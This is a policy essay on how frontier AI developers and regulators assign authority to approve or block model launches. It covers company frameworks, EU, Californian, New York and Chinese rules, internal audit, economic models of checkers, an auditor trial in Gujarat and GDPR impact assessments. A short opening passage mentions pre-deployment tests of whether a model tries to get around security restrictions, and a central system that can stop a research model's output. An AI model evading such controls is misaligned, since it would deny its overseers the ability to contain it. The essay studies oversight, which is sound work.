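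The review before internal deployment fills a gap in many release policies. Once deployed internally, a model leaves its isolated research environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI acknowledges greatly changes the risk. Before deployment, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves.

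The SAG has a modest part in these reviews. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group may check decisions at each stage and that the SSC oversees them, so the SAG's involvement does not appear to be automatic. The SAG does have the final say on one matter. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publicly disclose a safety incident, and the SAG decides if colleagues disagree. Because it can make embarrassing facts public, the SAG has some influence even though it has no right to stop a launch.

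OpenAI has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researchers who wrote the program included no way to stop it. This removes a technical obstacle to a refusal but does not settle who may give the order against the chief executive's wishes.

The quality of all these decisions depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

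### Four other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features that developers' policies share, meaning that the companies intend some internal and external oversight of how they carry out the policies. The policies vary considerably in how precisely they identify the person who decides. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 text with the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

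| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | What protects the approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses | Board | Nothing specific |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Not specified | Nothing specific |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | Nothing specific |
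| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified, though the board has general oversight | Protection from retaliation for staff who report concerns |
| xAI | Not specified, though "risk owners" manage particular risks | Not specified | Not specified | Whistleblower protection for staff who report imminent threats to the government |

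Microsoft comes closest to having an internal approver with a defined task. Staff must argue that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium and that its marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk. The executives who run the AI governance programme then accept or reject their recommendation. These executives have less reason to favour a launch than the head of the product would. But they can delegate the decision, and the framework has no rule for cases where the chief executive disagrees with them.

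Google DeepMind's rule could amount to a veto, depending on which governance body the company considers appropriate. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company releases it only after such a body has found the safety case adequate. In February 2025 it mentioned several internal councils that might make related decisions, including one on artificial general intelligence safety. The rule's wording would allow either a council of senior safety researchers or a council of product executives.

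Meta's leadership team can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the release. Meta's framework does not require anyone on the team to be independent of the product. xAI's policy offers the least help to someone who objects to a release. It gives each risk an owner, which makes it easier to know whom to blame if a safeguard fails, but it does not say whether the company will wait if an owner wants to stop a launch.

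### What the SaferAI scores add

The study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who worked with the nonprofit SaferAI, confirms that these gaps are typical. They scored twelve developers on 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit.

The benchmark is strict because it comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless by the standards of a young industry. The scores are also based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with internal auditors may score 0% on internal audit just because its AI safety framework doesn't mention them.

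The study also predates the 2026 revisions, so its figures do not reflect OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework or its training vetoes, or the replacement of Anthropic's system in February 2026. Anthropic's 75% for having an executive risk officer reflects the existence and duties of the post. The score is little indication of whether the officer could survive a dispute with the chief executive, since the policy does not protect the officer from removal.

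### What the law requires

A law could strengthen an internal approver by requiring a company to have one, forbidding a launch without that person's consent, or protecting that person from dismissal. Existing AI laws do little to require an approver, and none outside China forbids a launch without the approver's consent. They have made some progress on protection from dismissal.

#### The European Union

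The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its commitment on allocating responsibility is the most detailed official statement so far of how a developer should organise decisions about these risks.

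The Code describes a standard arrangement that satisfies the commitment. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the process. A head of internal audit or someone similar gives the board assurance about the whole system.

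This is the three lines model with a rule against combining two of the lines. Under the standard arrangement, neither an executive who ran both research and safety at OpenAI nor a Responsible Scaling Officer who led Anthropic's research could fill the monitoring role. The rule is not absolute, because the Code allows companies to allocate responsibilities to suit their structure, but a company that departs from the standard arrangement has to be ready to defend its choice.

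The monitoring executive can argue that a model's systemic risks are too high, but the Code does not give that executive a veto. The signatory company itself determines whether the risks are acceptable, and it may proceed with the model only if it has determined that they are. OpenAI's public summary names the board of its Irish subsidiary as the overseer for the EU but does not identify an executive who monitors the risks.

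Protection from dismissal is also partial. Signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. They also promise to give risk staff enough independence to assess risks without bias. An officer who reported a danger to the EU's AI Office would have a strong claim to protection, but one who only refused to approve a release would have to rely on the vaguer promise of independence.

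The AI Act gives internal objectors outside support, because the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A chief executive who expects the Commission to examine the file on a release has a reason to take an internal objection seriously, even if the objector has no formal power to stop the launch.

#### California and other states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, and the internal governance that puts these procedures into effect. A company can meet these requirements without appointing someone to approve these decisions.

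If a company writes a veto into its framework, however, the duty to comply could make the veto legally enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to the line in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that rules out deployment when the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but that force is limited because OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable. It is also debatable whether the reference to the Preparedness Framework makes the SAG's procedure part of the legal commitment. The law may even discourage companies from writing precise rules, since promising an officer a veto creates a legal risk that vaguer rules avoid.

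SB 53 is more useful to an approver who fears dismissal. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most internal approvers. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

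The protection covers disclosing a danger. An approver who explains the danger to a superior in writing may well have a claim, but one who refuses to sign without giving reasons may have none. In a dispute, it is therefore sensible for the approver to object in writing and describe the specific harm. This still would not stop the launch, and the company could sideline the approver in ways that are hard to challenge, such as abolishing the post in a reorganisation. An approver who thinks a model's benefits are too small to justify a moderate risk would also have difficulty claiming protection, because the danger might not be substantial enough to qualify.

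New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it focuses on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Requiring a developer to publish its procedure does not give anyone a veto, but it makes the lack of a veto easier to notice. The short reporting deadline may also help an approver indirectly, because executives know the state will quickly learn about a launch that goes badly wrong.

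Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could find that a company had launched a model without an approval that its own framework required. That would make bypassing an approver riskier, especially at a company with specific rules. If the rules let the chief executive decide alone, the auditor would have no missing approval to report.

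#### The federal bills

Three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress had not passed any of the three by early December 2026.

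These proposals give the main powers to the government rather than to a company's own staff. They could still strengthen an internal approver, who could warn the chief executive that a regulator was likely to reach the same conclusion. They could also weaken the approver, because once a regulator has approved a model, executives may treat the approver's remaining doubts as settled, even though the approver may know things about the model that the regulator does not.

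#### China's ethics committees

China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, require organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee. Work that falls under the rules cannot begin until it passes the committee's review. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and someone from outside the organisation. It can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it, and each decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present.

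Some AI projects also need a second review by outside experts, so an organisation cannot rely on a sympathetic committee alone. These projects include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings that pose risks to safety or health.

This is much closer to a legal veto than anything in the European or American rules. However, the review covers research activities and ethical risks in general, rather than whether a finished model is safe enough to release. The organisation also chooses the committee's members. The Measures require it to safeguard the committee's independence and limit terms to five years, with reappointment allowed. But members who hope to be reappointed depend on the organisation's goodwill, so the committee may rarely want to use its formal power to refuse.

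### Auditing the decision

Neither company policy nor Western law gives most approvers a secure veto. The strongest reason for internal audit at AI developers is that auditors could at least check how executives treat the approvers' advice. Schuett has proposed internal audit, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues have worked out the proposal in more detail. The auditors would examine a sample of past decisions and report to the board, but they would not approve launches.

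At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could check whether the Capabilities Report for a recent model reached the SAG before or after the decision. The auditor could also compare the raw test results with the summary the SAG received, to see whether anyone had softened a worrying finding. The auditor could then interview SAG members separately to learn whether any had objected, and check whether the written recommendation reflected their objections. Finally, the auditor could check whether the chief executive followed the recommendation and whether the company kept any conditions attached to the launch.

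The auditor can do all of this without knowing whether the model is safe, but needs access to drafts, messages and people, which directors seldom have. The SSC could use the results to decide which launches deserve its attention. Audits may also change behaviour in advance, because an executive who knows that auditors will read the file has a reason to record why he or she rejected the advice.

Audits are limited by their timing, because an auditor usually discovers an ignored objection after the launch. Developers now release major models every few months, so an annual audit could easily miss several releases. Auditors could review the most important launches within days, but working so close to the decision would make it harder for them to stay out of it.

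Auditors may also lack the expertise to recognise a badly designed test. A developer could recruit them from its own research teams, but former researchers may be reluctant to criticise colleagues they hope to work with again. Auditors trained in finance would be more detached but might check little more than whether forms were signed.

Capture by management is a more serious problem. Even if the board formally hires the head of internal audit, executives can influence what the team examines, how quickly it gets documents and how harshly it words its report. Auditors who own company stock have a financial interest in a successful launch. Ambitious auditors may hope to work later for the executives they are auditing. Boards can reduce these pressures by setting the audit plan themselves, paying auditors in cash and reading the report before management can edit it, but few outsiders would know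 whether they had.

Outside assessors have some advantages here. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. OpenAI's published rules for the SAG have no comparable provisions on conflicts of interest, although the SAG has more influence over a launch. Assessors who can publish are also harder to silence than employees. But they still depend on the company for access, which is why Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed them and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders.

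Even a thorough audit can only compare what a company did with what its rules require. If OpenAI's chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group at every launch, an auditor would have to report that the company had complied with the Preparedness Framework. Auditors should therefore also count how often the chief executive rejects the group's advice, and give the Safety and Security Committee the reasons for each rejection.

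## Theory and experiments on when a checker can refuse

An approver with a clear right to refuse may still approve almost everything because they know too little to object or have too much to lose. Economists have modelled both problems, and experiments with auditors have measured how much some of the remedies help.

### How ignorance leads to approval

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard model of the gap between formal and real authority. In the model, a boss has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for good projects and proposes one. In a launch decision, the approver corresponds to the boss, because the approver can refuse, and the product team corresponds to the subordinate.

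All the projects look alike until somebody studies them, and some would be disastrous. With effort, the boss has a probability E of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has a probability e. An informed boss picks the project they like best, which is worth B to them. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes their own favourite, which is worth αB to the boss on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of the effort, the boss can expect to gain:

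EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers the cases in which the boss has formal authority but the subordinate effectively decides. A boss who has learned nothing accepts the proposal, because a project that the subordinate likes is probably worth something to the boss too, while a blind choice could be a disaster. If E is 0.2, the boss effectively decides one time in five, and the rest of the time any proposal from an informed subordinate goes through.

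An approver's real authority therefore depends partly on how much time they have. In the model, a boss with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and a boss with an urgent decision investigates only briefly. If the boss trusts the subordinate enough, not checking at all can be the best choice. An approver who receives a long risk report two days before a planned launch likewise has little time to investigate, whatever rights the company's policy gives them.

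The basic model behind this result assumes that the boss would rather accept any project the subordinate might propose than do nothing. That assumption may not hold for dangerous AI models. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider what happens if one of the serious candidate projects would harm the boss. If the subordinate has evidence that the boss can verify, the boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project.

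This footnote may be the most useful part of the paper for an internal approver, because it means that an uninformed approver can withhold approval until staff show that the model is safe enough. This works only if the company's rules put the burden of proof on staff and the approver can check the evidence. For example, an approver can ask somebody to rerun a test, but can do little to check an assurance that the researchers feel confident.

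A right to refuse can also make staff less forthcoming. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who could make the boss's investigation easier by sharing information. The subordinate shares it if their interests are similar but withholds it if their interests are far apart, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule the subordinate's proposal. A product team that fears a refusal has the same reason to withhold information, so an approver with a strong veto also needs strong rights to obtain documents and question engineers.

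If overseers first hear about a dispute after a launch, as OpenAI's directors might, they can only reverse the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a boss in this position intervenes only if leaving the decision alone would do more harm than reversing it, so a right to intervene later mainly protects against large and obvious mistakes.

### Collusion without bribes

A checker may also know the truth and hide it. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied this problem in an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the owner would want to see, and can conceal it but not fabricate it. If the worker gains from the concealment, the supervisor and worker can share that gain at the owner's expense. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce communication within the organisation and supervisors' effort.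 To prevent them, the owner has to make disclosure worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence is to the worker.

The supervisor and worker may also make their deal before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended the model to a supervisor whom the worker pays to stop monitoring. They found that the owner can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Otherwise the problem is serious, because a supervisor who never looked has suppressed no evidence that could be discovered.

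Something similar can happen at an AI company without anyone paying cash. A head of research can offer the approver more staff, early access to results or an interesting next job, and in return the approver can decide not to ask for one more test, even if neither of them thinks of this as a bargain.

Rewarding an approver for disclosure is difficult, because a bonus for each problem found would encourage trivial findings. Giving other people the same evidence is an easier approach, and it makes the approver's silence less valuable. Circulating Risk Reports widely within the company, as Anthropic does, has this effect.

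### What a second signature adds

A company could require two approvals to try to solve both problems. How much this helps depends on whether the two approvers make the same mistakes.

In an invented example, two approvers each wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time. Either can stop the launch, so the company releases the model only if both are wrong. If p is each approver's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is:

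p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that two unrelated mistakes coincide. The second is the additional risk from the approvers' tendency to make mistakes together.

| Correlation between errors | Both approve the dangerous model | Chance that the second approver errs if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

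The second signature prevents four-fifths of a single approver's mistakes if the two approvers' errors are unrelated, but only one-fifth if the errors have a correlation of 0.75. Two executives who read the same report, come from the same research team and own shares in the same company could well make errors that are this strongly correlated.

The second signature can do harm if each approver relies on the other to be careful. Aghion and Tirole show that when several bosses share the benefits of checking, each may do less of it, although in some cases the extra checkers still improve the result. If the two approvers relaxed and their error rates rose to 30%, with the correlation still at 0.75, they would both be wrong at the same time in about 25% of cases. The company would then be safer with one careful approver.

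Approvers with different interests are less likely to rely on each other. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a conflict of interest between bosses can give each a reason to investigate for themselves, and can make a veto more likely. A company can also make the approvers' judgments less correlated by giving the second approver separate test results, or by asking both for a written opinion before they talk to each other.

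Independent approvers also block more safe models. Suppose two approvers each wrongly refuse 10% of safe models. Together they will block 19% when their errors are unrelated, and about 12% when their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

### What a refusal costs the officer

An approver who is well informed and thinks independently may still find it expensive to refuse. In another invented example, an officer owns $50 million of the company's shares, and a delay would reduce their value by 2%. A refusal also carries a 10% chance that the officer will lose $5 million in unvested pay, which is pay the company has promised but that the officer forfeits by leaving too early. The expected personal cost of refusing is:

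(2% × $50 million) + (10% × $5 million) = $1.5 million

| Safeguard | Expected cost that remains |
|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million |
| The board must approve a dismissal, which halves the risk of losing the unvested pay | $1.25 million |
| The officer keeps the unvested pay if dismissed | $1 million |
| The officer owns no shares, and the unvested pay is in cash | $0.5 million |
| The officer owns no shares and keeps the unvested pay if dismissed | Nothing |

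In this example, two-thirds of the officer's cost of refusing comes from the shares, so protecting the officer's job does not remove most of the pressure. Access to information makes a refusal better founded and an automatic delay makes it more effective, but neither reduces the cost to the officer.

Owning shares can also make an officer more cautious. If the launch had a 5% chance of causing a scandal that took 40% off the share price, refusing would save the officer an expected $1 million, which would exactly offset the loss from the delay. But the share price cannot fall below zero, so it does not reflect public harm beyond what the company could pay for, which would be most of the harm in a severe catastrophe.

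The dollar cost is also an imperfect measure of the pressure. A founder with $50 million can afford to lose $1.5 million, while an officer who lives on a salary may be much more afraid of losing $500,000 and a job.

Disclosing an officer's shareholding may not be enough. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which advisers helped others estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high gave inflated advice, and disclosing their conflict of interest could make the problem worse. A board that learns about an officer's shares should deal with the conflict rather than just note it.

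### The case against a protected veto

If a company removes all the personal penalties for refusing a release, its risk officer may refuse too often. An officer with no shares and a secure job loses nothing from a delay but would be blamed for a disaster, so it is safest for the officer to refuse whenever there is doubt, even if patients then wait longer for a useful medical tool. Product staff might also stop developing ambitious proposals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate works less hard to find good projects when the boss is more likely to interfere, and a boss can sometimes do better by giving up the right to decide.

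Aghion and Tirole also describe a partial remedy. A patient boss with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only when a proposal would do real damage, so the subordinates keep their initiative. An approver could do the same by explaining in advance what would lead to a refusal and quickly approving models that raise only minor concerns. Building such a reputation takes time, which is a reason to give the officer a secure term.

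The loss of initiative should also be smaller when the officer checks for plain misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is and closer monitoring improves behaviour. Hiding a bad test result is similar, so a company can police it strictly without discouraging good research. It is much harder to say in advance whether a new model's benefits will justify its risks, so the objection about lost initiative is stronger for that decision.

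A company can usually correct a mistaken refusal after a few more weeks of testing, but it cannot take back published weights. This is a reason to give the officer a veto over the riskiest decisions and let the board overrule a veto in writing within a fixed period. The board's power to overrule would limit the damage from an overcautious officer. However, directors with large shareholdings would bring back some of the financial pressure that the company had removed from the officer.

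### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence that checkers report more honestly when the people they check no longer choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

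Under the existing system, each industrial plant hired a private firm to measure its pollution and report to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a full audit cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

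The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the trial's 473 plants to a new system. For these plants, they chose each auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

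Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. In a summary of the trial, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. Changing the terms of the auditors' work therefore improved their reporting without finding more honest auditors.

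Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the summary, mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on very high readings at a few plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

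The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise the payments' timing. Assigning auditors at random would probably have achieved less without the higher fee, because auditors would still have lacked the money to do the work properly.

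More frequent checking seems to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the project, describes a parallel test that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Plants inspected more often received more citations for violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. An internal approver whose objections are filed for possible later action may have a similarly weak effect.

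### Bias on a fixed fee

The auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to please the plants. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) that working for one side can bias people's judgement even when they gain nothing from the bias.

Their first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

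The difference is modest, but the conditions made bias less likely. No real client was involved, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and several worried about how this reflected on them.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the researchers what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus for coming close to the value set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

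Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, which suggests that a fixed salary is not enough to make somebody impartial. The experiment could have missed an effect of money, because it had only 56 advisers across the three pay schemes and they stood to gain a few dollars, far less than an officer with $50 million in shares would.

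In the third experiment, with another 112 people, the researchers paid every adviser a fixed fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. The two sides' advisers still disagreed by about $5 million on average, and even advisers who never met their clients showed the bias. A friendly relationship did not make the bias significantly worse.

The advisers knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were right. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals often fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An officer's sincere belief in their own impartiality is therefore weak evidence that they are impartial.

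### From outside auditors to a salaried officer

An internal approver has a single employer, while an audit firm has many clients and can stay in business after losing one. The auditors in Gujarat also reported measurements that somebody else could repeat. Part of an approver's work can be repeated in the same way, but no instrument can measure whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

Re-checks carry over best to AI developers. An outside team could repeat a random sample of the tests behind each risk report and send the results to the board. For example, if staff had overstated how often a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the re-check would probably reveal it. Re-checks would improve the evidence that reaches the approver, but they could not show whether the approver weighed that evidence correctly.

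Random assignment is harder to copy in a company with only one approver, but the company could draw a second reviewer at random from a pool for each launch. The product team then could not choose a sympathetic reviewer or cultivate one in advance. To copy central payment, the board or a body such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust could set the officer's pay. The money would still come from the company, but the executives who wanted the launch would not control it.

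Raising the officer's salary would probably do little by itself. Di Tella and Schargrodsky, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when there was a reasonably high chance of an audit.

Honest reports also need somebody to act on them. The plants in Gujarat had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants in the year before the trial. If an AI company's officer reports a danger accurately but nobody has to respond, the company has much less reason to change its plans.

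Some evidence concerns people who check their own employer's work. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams inside one credit rating agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Staff in a separate unit can evidently judge better even though the same company pays them, but the study was not an experiment and does not show that the surveillance team could block a rating. Researchers have also run experiments with bank loan officers and internal auditors, whose position is closer to an approver's than an outside auditor's is.

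An AI developer could test its own risk officer by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. A developer could insert a serious flaw into some practice risk reports and count how often the officer finds it. It could also randomly vary whether a second approver sees the officer's opinion, and measure how far their errors are correlated. The officer would have to know that such tests take place, and the company would have to reveal each planted flaw before anyone acted on it. The results would show how well the officer detects problems, but not whether the chief executive would accept a refusal that cost the company money.

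## What data protection law requires of impact assessments and the officers who review them

European data protection law protects an internal critic better than AI developers' published policies do, but it gives that critic no power to stop anything. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, is legally responsible for that use. Before a risky use begins, the controller must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Many controllers must also appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises on the assessment. A public regulator called the supervisory authority enforces the rules.

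### A chatbot's memory, from screening to launch

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember users' conversations, so that someone who mentions a nut allergy in March doesn't get a recipe with almonds in June.

Staff begin by checking whether the feature needs a DPIA. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one if a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, especially if it involves new technology. Large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health information, always needs one. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, a use with two of nine listed warning signs normally needs a DPIA. The memory feature has at least four: the technology is new, the company has millions of users, some of them are children, and people tell chatbots very personal things.

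The DPIA then describes what the company will do with the data and why. "Improving the service" is too vague a purpose. Remembering a user's allergy for their benefit and training the next model on the same conversation are separate purposes, and the company has to justify each one.

Staff then assess necessity and proportionality by asking whether the company could achieve its purpose with less data. Keeping full transcripts is hard to defend if a short list of user-approved facts would work nearly as well. The company also needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't outweigh. For information about health, religion or sex life, it needs a further exception, such as explicit consent.

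A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) considers risks to people, not to the company. For example, a violent partner who opens a user's chatbot account could read about the user's plans to leave, and a chatbot on a shared family tablet could reveal a pregnancy to relatives. Staff estimate how likely and severe each harm is and, where appropriate, ask users or their representatives for their views.

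Staff then propose safeguards, such as deleting conversations after 90 days, letting users see and erase what the chatbot has stored about them, and excluding children's accounts. They also estimate the risk that would remain with those safeguards in place.

The company must ask the data protection officer (DPO) for advice. Suppose the DPO recommends that the memory feature stay off until a user turns it on, and that it never store health information. The head of product expects few people to turn it on and wants to launch with it on for everyone.

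The company can reject the DPO's advice. The GDPR leaves the decision to the controller, which is the company, and does not specify which manager makes it. If the company believes it has reduced the risk enough, it can launch.

If high risk remains, Article 36 requires the company to consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing the data. An authority that thinks the plan would break the law has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can take another six if the case is complex. It can also pause these deadlines while it waits for information, so a consultation may last longer than 14 weeks.

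Article 58 lets the authority restrict or ban a use of data, temporarily or permanently, even if the company never consulted it or did so and got no reply. A company that defies such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's authority used this power in 2023 to temporarily restrict ChatGPT.

So the procedure does contain a veto, but somebody outside the company holds it. The weak point is that the company itself judges whether the residual risk is high. A manager facing a 14-week delay has a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards have reduced the risk to medium. The DPO provides some protection, because Article 39 lets the officer consult the authority on any matter where appropriate, and the authority can then ask for the file.

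The company must also review the DPIA when the risk changes, for example if it later lets the chatbot share its memories with other apps.

### Why a large benefit cannot rescue an unlawful use

In a risk-benefit determination like Anthropic's, a large enough benefit can in principle justify a large risk. In a DPIA, the company instead assesses whether its use of personal data is necessary and lawful. Suppose the chatbot's memory would save users a million hours a year, but the company has no valid exception for storing what they say about their health. Despite that benefit, the company has to obtain explicit consent, remove the health information or abandon the feature.

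Benefits still matter in a DPIA. A company that relies on its legitimate interests has to weigh them against the interests of its users, and a feature that helps those users has a better case than one that only sells advertising. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of changes to the GDPR, would add that controllers should consider whether their interest benefits the person concerned and society at large. But a company can count benefits only within the tests the law sets, and can't use them to make up for a test the feature failed.

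This difference affects how strong an internal objection is. A court could confirm a DPO's claim that a feature has no legal basis, so a chief executive who ignores it takes a legal risk. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) argued that a model's benefits were too small for its risks, no court would have a standard for testing that judgement. OpenAI's rule against deploying a model with unacceptable residual risk is closer to a DPIA, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, whereas a controller cannot decide what is lawful.

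DPIAs have their own limitations as a model for AI safety. They deal with harm from the use of personal data, so a chatbot that gave detailed help with a biological weapon might pass. Companies also don't have to publish their DPIAs, and the 2017 guidelines only encourage them to release a summary. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, so an outside critic can often learn more about how Anthropic assessed a catastrophic risk than about how a company assessed a privacy risk.

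### How the law protects the DPO

Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer (DPO). Companies must also appoint one if their core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically, or using sensitive data, on a large scale. A company that stores the conversations of millions of chatbot users would very probably have to appoint one.

Article 38 requires the company to involve the DPO early in every matter that concerns personal data, and to provide resources and access to the data. Nobody may instruct the DPO on how to carry out the officer's tasks, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may do other work only if it creates no conflict of interest. Article 39 lists the DPO's tasks, which include advising the company, monitoring whether it complies with the law, and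 cooperating with the supervisory authority.

In the chatbot example, the head of product could not order the DPO to describe the risk as low, and the chief executive could not cut the DPO's bonus for recommending that the memory stay off by default.

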